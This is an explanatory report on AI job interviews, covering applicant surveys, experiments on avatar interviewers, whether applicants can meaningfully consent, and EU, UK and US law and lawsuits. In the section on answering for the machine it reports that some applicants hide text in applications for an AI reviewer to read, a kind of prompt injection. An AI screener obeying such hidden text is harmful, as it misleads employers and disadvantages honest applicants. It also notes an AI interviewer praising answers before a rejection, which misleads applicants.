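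YouGov, a polling company with less of a stake in the answer, found that 64% of Britons reject the use of AI to filter job applications, according to TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI* (August 2026). But that question was about screening applications, not interviewing. In the same poll, 70% preferred a face-to-face interview to a video call, so people may dislike AI interviews partly because they take place on a screen.

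When Greenhouse asked Americans what would make them abandon a hiring process, the top answer was a recorded video interview scored by AI with no human present (33%). Next came employers failing to disclose how they would use AI (27%), followed by AI monitoring and a compulsory AI-led interview (26% each). Similarly, in Avery and colleagues' experiment, the recorded format drove away far more people than being told that AI would score them. Only 19% of the Americans Greenhouse surveyed wanted less AI in hiring than there is now. That finding suits Greenhouse, which sells AI for hiring, but the same survey also produced results that reflect badly on the industry. For example, 70% said nobody had clearly told them about the AI before their latest AI interview.

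### Why people who have done one sound happier

Applicants in real hiring are much less hostile. At PSG, they rated AI interviews about as highly as human ones overall, though Fortune (2025) notes that they found the conversation less natural. In Greenhouse's October survey, between 68% and 71% of people who had tried a given AI format said it let them show their skills well, compared with 76% for their most recent human interview. Nine in ten respondents also reported at least one problem with their human interviews, most often that the interviewer had decided based on first impressions.

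One reason for the contrast is that the surveys and the interview ratings draw on different people. A general survey includes people who quit partway through an AI interview and people who have never taken one and are imagining it. Ratings of the interview itself come mostly from those who stayed. This probably explains why, in the Greenhouse data, recorded video is the most common reason for walking out, yet people who have tried it rate it about the same as the other AI formats. Those who hated the idea most may have left without recording anything.

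People also risk more by turning down a real interview than an imaginary one, because they may lose income they need for rent. An applicant hoping for an offer may be reluctant to complain about the employer's interview, even in a survey that has no bearing on the hiring decision.

The alternative to an AI interview matters at least as much. For many applicants, it is realistically no conversation at all, rather than the talk with a friendly human that a poll question invites them to imagine. In the October survey, 81% of US job seekers said an employer had rejected them in the past year without a single conversation. When a human conversation was not an option, 36% preferred to send only a written application and 27% chose the AI interview, far more than chose to withdraw.

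None of this makes the hostile answers wrong. People can sincerely object to a practice and still go along with it because they need work. A good rating from someone in that position shows that they found the interview tolerable, not that they approve of it.

### What applicants say to each other

Sakib and colleagues studied what people write about one-way AI interviews when no pollster is asking. They collected 18,285 posts, comments and replies from 11 Reddit forums, dating from January 2023 to March 2025, and sorted them by theme. Adding up their counts across the forums gives:

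| Main theme | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Feeling disrespected | 25% |
| How to present yourself to the software | 24% |
| Lack of transparency | 18% |
| Expectations that the interview didn't meet | 15% |
| Positive acceptance | 14% |
| Accessibility problems | 3% |

The mix of responses depends heavily on the forum. On r/antiwork, 44% of entries were about disrespect and 9% were positive, compared with 14% and 26% on r/careerguidance. A summary of applicants' views drawn from social media therefore mostly reflects the choice of forum. The table is better evidence of the kinds of complaint people have than of how common each one is among applicants.

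The researchers then interviewed 17 people. Many had expected something like the chatbots they used at home, partly because of how employers worded the invitations, but found the system rigid and impersonal despite its conversational tone. They acknowledged that it was consistent and efficient, but mostly accepted it reluctantly rather than out of trust, and some felt devalued. Neurodivergent participants described being shut out and shared ways of coping. Some people had used workarounds to get past the system, which they justified by saying it was unfair to begin with.

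In a second study, Sakib and colleagues tested whether small design changes would help. They divided 180 people into six groups of 30. One group could re-record their answers, another could edit them, and a third could do both. The other three groups received encouraging feedback, evaluative feedback, or both. Editing gave people a greater sense of control and competence. Re-recording was useful but sometimes frustrating, and having both options made it harder to decide what to do. People found encouraging feedback supportive and evaluative feedback helpful but distant.

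Groups of 30 are small, and the test measured feelings rather than scores. Editing still looks like the most promising of these changes, because if applicants can edit the transcript itself, they can also correct speech recognition errors.

### A rejection from an avatar

*Skin-Deep Bias* tested whether the interviewer's face affects how people take a rejection. The researchers recruited participants online in the UK, Germany and the US, and analysed results from 215 of them, all of whom identified as Black or white and as women or men. Each person had a video interview, typically about three minutes long, for an imaginary customer support job. The interviewer was a lifelike avatar, Black or white and male or female, and all four avatars had the same voice settings. Afterwards, each participant saw a recorded video in which the same avatar turned them down, whatever they had said in the interview.

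Participants then rated the fairness of the outcome from 1 to 5.

| Avatar shared the participant's | Average fairness rating |
|---|---|
| race and gender | 2.92 |
| gender only | 2.64 |
| race only | 2.62 |
| neither | 2.90 |

People who shared only one of the two characteristics with the avatar gave lower fairness ratings than people who shared both or neither, and those two groups gave almost the same ratings. The researchers suggest that mixed cues invite closer scrutiny, though they didn't test this.

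Participants also rated how much they agreed that their ethnicity had influenced how the interviewer treated them. Agreement averaged 2.19 when the avatar was of a different race and 1.82 when it was of the same race. Both averages fall on the "disagree" side of the scale, so most people did not think the avatar was prejudiced.

These effects are small. The fairness pattern accounts for about 2% of the variation in ratings, and it could be a fluke, since p = 0.03 and the study examined many outcomes. Participants earned £4.27 for a 20-minute task, with no job at stake. A real rejection would hurt more, which might strengthen the effect of the avatar's face or mask it.

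In the comments, one participant said the interviewer had praised their answers, and added, "I was surprised to hear that I wasn't selected." Language models often give encouragement, and an applicant may reasonably take "great answer" as a hint about the decision. Employers could avoid this by having the software thank applicants for their answers without commenting on their quality.

### Feeling fairly treated and being fairly treated

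In the avatar experiment, the decision did not depend on anyone's answers, so it was equally arbitrary for every participant, yet their fairness ratings varied with the avatar's face. Before the rejection, participants of both races had also trusted the Black avatars slightly more than the white ones (5.64 against 5.28 on a seven-point scale), and had felt more comfortable with the idea of AI assessing them when the avatar was Black. If these effects held in real hiring, an employer could raise applicants' satisfaction by changing the avatar without fixing a biased scoring model.

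A tool might also treat every group fairly and still seem cold and unjust to applicants. Sakib and colleagues cite earlier research finding that many applicants consider algorithmic hiring less fair than human hiring, even when the result favors them.

Surveys of perceived bias can't replace an audit, because applicants can't see whom else the software passes. In Greenhouse's May survey, 36% of Americans reported age bias from AI interviewers and 36% reported it from human ones. For race or ethnicity, the figure was 27% for both. Sharawn Tipton, the company's chief people officer, concluded, "AI isn't fixing bias, it's scaling it. Candidates can feel that." But identical rates of perceived bias don't show that the actual bias is identical, let alone that AI is spreading it.

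Applicants' perceptions also matter because people who feel insulted may withdraw, which changes who is left to hire. Their complaints can also help an auditor find faults that pass rates would not reveal, such as missing captions.

### Answering for the machine

Applicants also change what they say. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports a dozen experiments with more than 13,000 participants in total. People who expected AI to assess them emphasised their analytical side more, and their intuition and emotions less, than people who expected a human assessor. They did so because they believed AI values analytical traits more. When the researchers got participants to question that belief, the effect weakened. The effect could be smaller in a full interview, because keeping up an act through half an hour of conversation is harder than adjusting a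 description of yourself for a study.

Other changes are less deliberate. Research that Sakib and colleagues review finds that people in AI interviews tend to speak less, show fewer expressions and try less to manage the impression they give, largely because they are stressed and get no response from the interviewer. Some of this might make answers more honest, but it also gives the software less to score.

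An interview score is harder to interpret when applicants may change their answers to suit what they think the software rewards. For example, an applicant for a hospice job might earn 4 out of 5 for empathy if she were talking to a person. But she has heard that AI rewards logic, so she tells the software how she reorganised the medication schedule and leaves out how she comforted a frightened family. The software gives her a 3, which is correct for the answer she gave, but the score now depends partly on her guess about the software.

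Wrong guesses about what the tool rewards change the ranking only when some applicants guess better than others. An applicant whose university careers office has explained how the tool works, or who has a friend who passed the same interview, will do better than an equally good applicant who relies on rumour. Paid coaching could widen that gap if the coach knows the actual criteria. Generic advice to "sound analytical for the AI" may hurt applicants when the employer is looking for warmth.

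Many job seekers already use tactics to get past screening software when they apply. In Greenhouse's October survey, 62% of US respondents had tried at least one. Of those, 40% (about a quarter of all US respondents) had added skills or keywords they didn't have, and a third had hidden text in the application for an AI reviewer to read. Hidden text has no obvious equivalent in a spoken interview, but applicants who have learned to tailor their writing to software will probably try to tailor their spoken answers too.

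Employers can reduce the advantage of inside knowledge by telling every applicant which skills the software will score. In the October survey, 40% of job seekers said that an explanation of the evaluation would make them more willing to take an AI interview. Applicants will rehearse if they know the criteria, but they already rehearse with worse information. Rehearsal is a greater risk in one-way interviews, where the first applicants can pass the exact questions on to everyone else, than in conversations where the follow-ups depend on the answers. Publishing the criteria while varying the questions seems a sensible compromise.

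### Does human review make a rejection easier to accept?

In the October survey, 49% of job seekers said human review of their responses would make them more willing to take an AI interview. This was the most popular choice, ahead of an explanation or the chance to ask questions. Human review before a rejection was also the second most popular legal requirement, at 52%, behind advance notice that the employer will use AI (55%).

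These answers are about a promised review, and neither Greenhouse survey followed rejected applicants through an actual one. The surveys therefore can't show whether a review made people feel better or ever got anyone the job. An employer could easily make applicants feel better without hiring any of them. In Wilson and colleagues' résumé experiment, people largely reproduced the choices of a biased AI. A reviewer who did the same would confirm nearly every rejection, and an applicant who was told that a person had looked at her case might accept the result more readily than she should.

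The useful number is the *reversal rate*, the share of the software's rejections that reviewers overturn. A low rate could mean the software is accurate or reviewers are deferring to it, and only a blind check of a sample of rejections would show which.

Applicants also have to know about a decision before they can ask for a review of it, and about half of the Americans in Greenhouse's May survey who had completed an AI interview never learned the result.

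## Can an applicant meaningfully consent to an AI interview?

Employers tend to treat an applicant's decision to take an AI interview as consent, but whether it is depends on what counts as consent.

The standard account of consent comes from medical ethics. *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) distinguishes two senses of consent. In the first, a person knowingly and intentionally authorises something, and nobody else controls the decision. In the second, a person does whatever an institution's rules count as consent, such as signing a form. A patient who signs without reading has consented only in the second sense, and so has an applicant who clicks a button to reach the first question.

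*Meaningful consent* is consent in the first sense. The applicant must have the relevant information and understand it, be free to refuse, agree to something specific, and be able to change her mind later. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, similarly requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national privacy regulators, explains these requirements in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020).

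### Testing a "click to continue" notice

Here is an invented notice of a familiar kind:

> This interview uses AI. By clicking Continue, you agree to our privacy policy and to the recording of your answers, which we and our partners may use to assess your application and improve our services.

Consent given by clicking a button passes the test of being a clear action, but it does badly on the other tests. Under the European guidance, scrolling down a page isn't a clear action.

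**Information.** The applicant learns that the interview "uses AI", but not whether the AI asks the questions, scores the answers or rejects people. According to the EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), she should at least know who controls her data, what data they collect and why, and that she can withdraw her consent. Real notices are often no better than the invented one. The ICO, the UK regulator, reports in *Key findings* that most of the privacy information it reviewed was too general to inform candidates properly. Employers often only described the tool vaguely or referred candidates to another company's privacy policy. Many hadn't told candidates about automated decisions because they didn't think they were making any.

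Some employers cannot explain how the software scores applicants. Privacy International tested two platforms and found that recruiters had little more insight into the scoring than candidates did.

Telling people that AI is involved affects whether they participate. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* describes a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers. Participation was about a quarter lower among people told that AI would match them with employers than among those told that a human would do it or told nothing. The last two groups participated at about the same rate, perhaps because people assume a human is involved unless they hear otherwise. The experiment was about matching, not interviews, but it suggests that an employer who doesn't disclose the use of AI will keep some applicants who would have left had they known.

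To give meaningful consent, an applicant needs to understand which qualities the software will rate, whether a person will check the result, and what happens if she says no. She doesn't need to know how a language model works, just as a patient doesn't need to know pharmacology to consent to an anaesthetic.

**Freedom to refuse.** The applicant can either click Continue or close the window, which ends the application. The European Data Protection Board rejects a similar arrangement on websites, the "cookie wall" that hides content until the visitor accepts tracking.

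One click covers the recording, the assessment and an undefined aim to "improve our services". For consent to be specific, the EDPB wants it given separately for each purpose, and it considers "improving user experience" too vague to count as a purpose.

**Withdrawal.** Withdrawing should be as easy as agreeing, which here means about one click. The notice offers no way to do it.

### Three agreements in one click

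The notice also combines three things that an applicant might reasonably feel differently about: talking to a machine, being scored by one, and letting the company keep or reuse the recording. At PSG, applicants interviewed by the voice agent talked to a machine and perhaps had their recordings kept or reused, but they were not scored by a machine, because a recruiter made the decision. In a one-way interview scored by software, applicants may be scored by a machine without talking to one.

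A refusal that cost the applicant nothing would look different in each case.

| What the applicant agrees to | What she would get if she refused |
|---|---|
| Talking to a machine | A person asks the same questions, about as soon |
| Being scored by software | A person rates her answers without seeing a score |
| Having the recording kept or reused | The employer deletes it once the decision is final |

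People probably think least about the third. PSG gave Jabarian and Henkel the raw transcripts of interviews from 34,109 applications. The researchers used Google's Gemini model to label who was speaking and then to remove identifying details. A university ethics committee had approved the study, and a formal agreement covered the data. Still, an applicant answering questions about night shifts is unlikely to expect another company's language model to process her answers for an economics paper. Vendors can also add information that she never gave them. Manatal, one of the platforms Privacy International tested, offers "candidate enrichment", which includes collecting public social media data to build profiles of applicants.

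Training a model on interview recordings is the hardest use to undo. A company can delete a recording on request, but that doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it. The applicant therefore needs a real choice before training begins.

It is easiest to offer an applicant a free choice about whether her answers are used to train a model. The employer doesn't need that training to decide whether to hire her, so it can put an unticked box on the form and ignore whether she ticks it when making the decision. It is much harder to make scoring optional, because the employer bought the software to avoid having people do the scoring.

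### Does needing the job defeat consent?

Adam Jackson, whose company Braintrust distributes AI interviewers, told Fortune (2025), "if you want a job, you're gonna go through this thing." He also argued that applicants can't be rejecting the technology in large numbers, because clients would then find it useless. But if people have to go through an AI interview to get a job, their participation is weak evidence that they accept it.

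The philosophical argument against consent is that the applicant's agreement isn't voluntary. She needs an income, and the employers who might realistically hire her require an AI interview, so refusing means going without the income. Olsaretti argues in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004) that a choice isn't voluntary if someone makes it because she has no acceptable alternative.

An applicant with no alternative may still agree to an AI interview voluntarily, for example because they are glad to do it at eleven at night, when no recruiter is working. The argument that consent is involuntary applies to applicants who agree because they have no alternative and would otherwise have refused.

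Whether consent is free also depends on how common AI interviews are, which no single employer controls. An applicant who approaches 20 employers and refuses every AI interview gives up about two chances if a tenth of employers use them, and about ten if half do. An employer using the same notice could therefore obtain free consent in the first market but not in the second.

Defenders of AI interviews have three replies.

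Needing a job doesn't by itself invalidate an applicant's consent, because hard choices can still be free. A patient who will die without an operation can validly consent to it. If need alone cancelled consent, nobody short of money could validly accept a job, and treating poor people as unable to make agreements would hardly help them. But a surgeon can't offer the cure without the operation, whereas an employer can usually fill a vacancy without having software score the interview. The better objection is therefore that the employer bundles the AI interview with consideration for the job, so the applicant can't refuse one without giving up the other.

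Nozick argues in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that when other people's actions limit someone's options, her choice is involuntary only if they had no right to act as they did. On this view, whether an applicant voluntarily consents to an AI interview depends on whether the employer has a right to require one.

Another reply is that applicants never consented to human interviewers' biases either, such as the lower scores Avery and colleagues' evaluators gave in the late morning. This is true, so consent was never what made an ordinary interview acceptable, and it would be odd to demand it only when the interviewer is software. This seems a good answer to the complaint about being judged by a machine. It is a weaker answer on recordings, since a human interviewer doesn't usually keep a copy of the applicant's voice that a company can reuse for years. Applicants also have a lifetime's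 experience of how people judge them, and almost none of how a scoring model does.

The remaining reply is that employers may set their own process. A haulage firm can require a driving test, and no one asks whether the applicants meaningfully consented to it. This is probably the strongest of the three replies, but it implies that consent is unnecessary, not that applicants gave it. The driving test is acceptable because it tests driving and treats people fairly. An employer who defends an AI interview this way therefore has to show that the score is relevant to the job and doesn't disadvantage people for an accent or a disability, which many employers can't yet do.

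An applicant who needs the job and has no other way to get it usually gives weak consent at best to being scored. The scoring can still be acceptable, but the employer needs a justification other than consent.

### When applicants could choose

In the PSG experiment, a third group could choose between a recruiter and the AI voice agent. Of the 13,396 people assigned to this group, 13,079 made a choice, and 78% of those picked the AI.

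People who applied online chose the AI interviewer more often (82%) than those who walked into a recruitment office (69%). Convenience is a likely reason, since applicants could do the AI interview whenever they liked. Among survey respondents, 77% of those who expected AI to be good for them at work had chosen it, compared with 65% of those who expected it to be bad for them.

The way PSG offered the choice may have led slightly more applicants to choose the AI. If an applicant didn't respond in time, the voice agent phoned, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they preferred. Some people may have found it awkward to turn down the AI they were already talking to. But at the recruitment offices a recruiter asked the question in person, and most applicants still chose the AI.

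This is good evidence that many people don't mind talking to a machine when a person makes the decision, but it can't show whether they would accept a machine scoring them. The human option also had a drawback, since choosing it could mean a longer wait.

Applicants who chose the AI did slightly worse in the tests after the interview, averaging 3.14 out of 6 in language and 47.5 out of 100 in analytical skills, against 3.37 and 49.8 for those who chose a recruiter. Applicants who dropped out before the tests have no scores, and the kinds of people who dropped out may have differed between the two groups. Jabarian and Henkel therefore also compared applicants who chose each type of interviewer with applicants the firm assigned to the same type. The pattern was similar, but three of the four differences were no longer statistically significant after adjusting for applicants' characteristics.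 There is probably a gap, but it is small.

### What the choice gives away

Even a small gap creates a problem for consent, because the employer can learn something from the option an applicant picks. Jabarian and Reshidi model this in *Choice as Signal*, which Chicago Booth summarises in *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*.

Suppose the 78% who choose the AI would average 50 on a test and the 22% who choose a human would average 60 (both averages are invented). Before the interview, an employer that knows nothing else about an applicant should expect the overall average, 0.78 × 50 + 0.22 × 60 = 52.2. If it learns that she chose the AI, its estimate falls by 2.2 points to 50. If she chose a human, it rises by 7.8 points to 60. The rise is bigger because choosing a human is rarer and therefore more informative.

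Now suppose the employer interviews two people who both score 55. It estimates each person's ability as the midpoint between the interview score and its earlier expectation, and advances anyone whose estimate is above 53.

- If it ignores the choice, both applicants get (52.2 + 55) / 2 = 53.6, and both advance.
- If it uses the choice, the one who picked a human gets (60 + 55) / 2 = 57.5 and advances. The one who picked the AI gets (50 + 55) / 2 = 52.5 and doesn't.

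They gave equally good interviews, and the second lost her place by answering what looked like a question about convenience.

The model compares three situations with one in which the employer assigns the interviewer.

| | Employer | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Employer ignores the choice | Loses | Gain overall |
| Employer uses it, applicants don't know | Gains | Stronger ones gain, weaker ones lose |
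| Employer uses it, applicants know | Gains slightly | Stronger ones gain slightly, weaker ones lose |

In the first situation, applicants pick whichever interviewer is more likely to flatter them. The employer takes the results at face value and hires more people, including some who don't suit the job.

In the third, applicants try to manage what their choice signals. Suppose, in the same example, that some of the people who preferred the AI switch to a human to look stronger. If they make up 10% of all applicants and average 50, the group choosing a human now averages (22 × 60 + 10 × 50) / 32, or about 56.9. The advantage of choosing a human shrinks from 10 points to about 7. But people who prefer the AI and choose it still look weaker than average, and those who switched have given up the interview they wanted.

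The model assumes that applicants choose strategically. *AI Adoption as Screening Design*, an article about the research, explains that strong applicants may want the interviewer who measures their strengths accurately, while weak ones may prefer a noisier one. Its preliminary estimates from PSG don't fit this explanation very well. The AI measured analytical skills more precisely than recruiters did (9.66 against 7.55, where higher means less noise), and the two were nearly equal on language (7.86 against 7.95). Weak applicants who wanted a noisier interviewer should therefore have avoided the AI, but the applicants who chose it had lower analytical scores. Convenience may explain the PSG choices better than strategy. The choice is a useful signal either way, because the employer only needs the two groups to differ.

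At PSG, an applicant's choice of interviewer was a weak signal. Based on the real analytical scores, choosing the AI would lower an employer's estimate of the applicant's score by about 0.5 points out of 100, and choosing a human would raise it by about 1.7. There is also no sign that offering the choice did applicants much harm or good. The paper's totals imply that about 9.2% of applicants given the choice received a job offer, compared with 8.7% of those assigned a human and 9.7% of those assigned the AI.

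Another employer might find a bigger gap and use it to assess applicants. If so, a promise that "your choice won't affect your application" is false, and the applicant's consent is not freely given even though they had two options.

An employer could address this by hiding the applicant's choice from whoever makes the decision, but that is hard to do. For online applicants, PSG's recruiters could see that the AI had done an interview but not whether the applicant had asked for it. That worked because the experiment also assigned tens of thousands of people to the AI. When every applicant gets a choice, everyone the AI interviewed must have chosen it. The employer would then have to remove any sign of whether the AI or a person did the interview, or forbid reviewers and software to use that information.

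Chicago Booth suggests that policymakers may need to limit the use of such data or have employers assign interviewers arbitrarily. Arbitrary assignment would stop the choice of interviewer from counting against weaker applicants, but only by removing that choice. The simulations in *AI Adoption as Screening Design* favour giving everyone both kinds of interview, which the paper says would raise job offers by about 7% and cut involuntary departures by about 24%. This might well produce better matches, but it would also take more of each applicant's time and leave no way to avoid the AI.

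### Why European regulators doubt applicants' consent

EU regulators reached a similar conclusion about unequal bargaining power long before AI interviewers existed. WP29, the EDPB's predecessor, wrote that employees can seldom freely give, refuse or revoke consent because they depend on their employer. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines extend the point to "current or future employees", and so to applicants, and cite assessment forms as something employees could hardly refuse without feeling pressure.

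The guidelines allow exceptions only where refusing has no adverse consequences at all. In their example, a film crew films in part of an office, and staff who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere in the building meanwhile. An AI interview would meet that standard if the employer offered a human interview that was just as quick and counted just as much.

Employers can be fined for relying on consent where it isn't appropriate. Greece's data protection authority fined the accounting firm PwC in 2019 for doing this with its staff, as Blake Morgan's *€150,000 GDPR fine for wrongly using consent* describes. That case involved existing employees, not applicants.

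The UK regulator, the ICO, spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about automated recruitment, including CV scoring, assessment games and interview scoring. The ICO's *Lawful basis* reports that most were still relying on consent or on a contract with the candidate. The ICO told them that consent was unlikely to be appropriate at most stages, because candidates might think that refusing would end their application. The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* says that this was not an audit. Employers with something to hide probably did not take part, so practice elsewhere may be worse.

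The regulator recommends relying on "legitimate interests" instead, according to the law firm Wiggin. An employer using this basis doesn't ask permission, but it has to show that it has a valid purpose, that it needs the data for that purpose, and that applicants' interests don't outweigh it. The ICO's *Data protection and recruitment* gives the example of a call centre with many applications. The call centre reasons that it has to shortlist somehow, that it asks everyone for similar information and judges them by the same criteria, and that rejecting some people is a foreseeable part of recruitment.

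UK law used to allow fully automated decisions only if the person explicitly consented, a contract made them necessary, or another law required or authorised them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifted that restriction for most recruitment. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) tells applicants that the law has made automation easier but employers must have safeguards in place.

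The old restriction still applies to sensitive information such as health data. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* explains that a fully automated decision using such information generally needs the person's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contractual or legal basis. This is a problem for interviews because people mention sensitive things when they talk. If an applicant explains a gap in her work history by describing an illness, and software uses the answer to reject her, the employer may need her explicit consent, which the regulator doubts she can freely give. A similar problem exists in the EU, where the EDPB lists automated decisions among the cases that can require explicit consent.

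### What US consent laws require

American law accepts an applicant's consent more readily. Illinois passed the first US law on AI in job interviews, the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, which took effect in 2020. It covers employers that use AI to analyse videos they ask applicants to record. Before the interview, the employer must tell the applicant that AI may assess her, explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses, and get her consent. The employer can share the video only with people whose expertise or technology it needs to evaluate her. If she asks, it must delete the video within 30 days and tell anyone else with a copy to do the same.

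The Act handles information and withdrawal much better than the "click to continue" notice, but it does very little to make consent free. An employer can't use AI to evaluate applicants who haven't consented, but the Act doesn't require it to offer them another kind of interview or to consider them at all, so it can comply by dropping everyone who says no. The Act also sets out no penalties and no explicit right for applicants to sue. Because it covers recorded video, it doesn't appear to apply to a phone call with a voice agent like PSG's.

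Maryland's rule, also from 2020, is narrower still. An employer may not use facial recognition to create a template of an applicant's face during an interview unless she signs a waiver. The waiver must state in plain language her name, the date, that she consents to facial recognition, and whether she has read the waiver. The rule doesn't cover software that scores only a transcript. The practice it restricts may also have become rarer. HireVue has dropped facial analysis from new assessments, and the UK regulator saw no employers using AI to process biometric data in video interviews, for example to detect emotions.

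Applicants get stronger protection from an older law that isn't specific to hiring, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face geometry, among other things. Before collecting any of these, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, and the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they don't have to prove any further harm. A company that scanned the faces of 1,000 applicants without a release could owe $1 million to $5 million.

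In *Deyerler v. HireVue*, applicants used this law to sue HireVue, alleging that its video interview software had captured their facial geometry without proper consent. A federal judge allowed the case to proceed in February 2024, ruling only that the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation.

Whether the same law covers voice interviews depends on what the software does. Recording or transcribing speech doesn't necessarily create a voiceprint, a measurement of a voice that can identify the speaker. A tool that checks whether the same person is speaking throughout the interview is more likely to create one.

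The Illinois biometric law and the EU guidance take nearly opposite positions on whether consent must be freely given. The Illinois law defines a written release to include one that an employee signs *as a condition of employment*. The EU guidance treats such a condition as a reason to presume the consent invalid. In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, the Illinois law requires consent in the second sense, where following the procedure is enough, and the EU guidance is meant to get closer to the first.

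### Is consent the wrong safeguard?

Consent arguably shouldn't carry much weight here. Relying on it puts the burden on the applicant, who has the least information and the most to lose. It also doesn't fix problems with the interview itself. If speech recognition garbles an applicant's answers because of her accent, it will still do so after she clicks Continue. The EDPB's guidelines say that, in data protection generally, consent doesn't reduce an organisation's duty to treat people fairly or excuse it for collecting data it doesn't need.

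On this view, three other measures should provide most of the protection: a duty on employers to test the tool for bias and relevance, a human alternative for applicants who want one, and a right to contest the result. Illinois has moved slightly in this direction. Since 2022, an employer that relies solely on AI analysis of a video to decide who gets an in-person interview has had to report the race and ethnicity of the people who do and don't get one. The state can therefore look for bias without depending on applicants to refuse or complain.

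The main argument for keeping consent is that it gives applicants a veto, however weak, while the duties that replace it depend on employers complying and regulators enforcing them. The UK regulator found that employers relying on legitimate interests had generally completed the required assessment, but many employers it spoke to hadn't fully assessed whether their tools were fair. *UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026), a post on the law firm DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge, predicts that employers with large numbers of applications will often find it impractical to give a person a genuine role in every decision. It expects many to accept instead that their decisions are automated and apply the required safeguards. If those safeguards amount to no more than a web form that nobody reads, applicants will have lost a weak veto without gaining any protection.

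The right safeguard seems to depend on what the applicant is agreeing to. Consent suits reusing recordings, training models and creating face or voice templates, because an employer can honour a refusal without changing how it hires. Scoring is better governed by fairness duties, because most applicants can't realistically refuse it. Talking to a machine falls somewhere in between. For that, the option of a human interviewer does more good than a consent form, provided applicants aren't afraid to ask for it. D.K., the Deaf applicant at Intuit, said she was afraid to ask. An employer could reduce that fear by offering everyone both options in the invitation, with no reason required.

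It could also check whether applicants can ask for a human interviewer without penalty, as it claims. With their agreement, it could give all the applicants who asked for a human the same interview, but tell the reviewer that a randomly chosen half had requested it and that the firm had assigned it to the rest. If the first half got fewer offers, asking for a human would be hurting applicants' chances.

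## What does the law give applicants, and who is liable?

An applicant who had no real choice about taking an AI interview may still have legal recourse. Depending on where she lives, her rights can include notice that software is involved, an interview adapted to her disability, an explanation, review by a person, and compensation for discrimination. European law is strongest on explanations and human review. American law offers little of either, but a single discrimination suit can cover thousands of people.

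Most of these duties fall on the employer. The main question in *Mobley v. Workday*, a US case about software that screens applications, is whether the vendor is also liable. As of December 2026, no court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### Notice

No general federal law in the United States requires employers to tell applicants that AI will assess them, but some states and cities do. New York City requires ten business days' notice. Since 1 January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has made it a civil rights violation to use AI in recruitment or hiring without giving notice. The amendment requires notice to an "employee", but this presumably includes applicants because the requirement covers recruitment.

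From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses covered by its privacy law to give notice before they use automated technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in hiring. The rule would not apply to an employer whose recruiters actually weigh each score.

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 that would have required notice, reasons for a rejection, and an appeal to a person where feasible. The legislature postponed it from February to 30 June 2026, and efforts to rewrite it have continued. A Colorado applicant's rights under the law depend on which version, if any, was in force when the employer rejected her.

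In the EU, the AI Act requires systems that talk to people to disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious. The rule took effect in August 2026 and covers phone voice agents. It doesn't require them to disclose that software will also score the answers. The duty to disclose scoring comes mainly from the GDPR, which requires employers to tell people about solely automated decisions.

Applicants can't use their other rights if they don't know that AI assessed them. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that US lawsuits over hiring software have been rare, and that experts say this is partly because applicants don't know when employers use it.

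### Accommodation

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for disabled applicants unless this would cause undue hardship. For an AI interview, that might mean captions typed by a person, extra time, or a human interviewer. Britain and the EU have similar duties. Applicants should ask the employer for accommodations, even if a vendor sent the invitation, because the employer can't hand this duty to someone else. The complaint against Intuit and HireVue rests partly on a refused request of this kind.

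California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the duty directly to software. Under them, a tool that analyses tone of voice, facial expressions or reaction time may discriminate against disabled people, and the employer may have to offer an accommodation. Employers must also keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, so a rejected applicant's lawyer can request it.

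An accommodation only helps with obstacles the applicant can foresee, such as a lack of captions. She can't ask for an exception to a scoring rule she has never heard of.

### An explanation

American employers can generally reject someone without giving a reason. Applicants are trying to get around this by suing Eightfold, a vendor whose software recommends candidates to recruiters, under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and a similar state law. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes the case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, which was filed in a California court on 20 January 2026. The applicants' lawyers include a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces federal discrimination law.

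The credit-reporting law also applies when a company gathers information about people and sells reports on them for use in hiring. The employer must get the applicant's written permission and give her a copy of the report before rejecting her because of it. She can then dispute mistakes. If an interview score counted as such a report, an applicant could see it in time to correct a garbled transcript.

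Chang suggests that the lawyers chose a credit-reporting claim because Eightfold only makes recommendations, so it is harder to hold the company responsible for a rejection. A simpler reason may be the evidence required. A discrimination claim needs statistics on who passed, which the applicant doesn't have. A credit-reporting claim only needs proof that the vendor produced a report and that nobody followed the required procedure.

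The credit-reporting law may not cover some AI interviews. It exempts reports that contain only information about a company's own dealings with the person, and a vendor could argue that an interview fits this exemption. The argument would be weaker for a vendor that adds data from social media or other sources.

Under the GDPR, European applicants can ask an employer for a copy of their personal data, and the employer normally has a month to reply. The copy should include the recording, the transcript and the score. If the decision was solely automated, applicants can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

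The EU's Court of Justice explained that phrase in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian woman refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data in a form she can understand, and a formula alone isn't enough. If the company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs her interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

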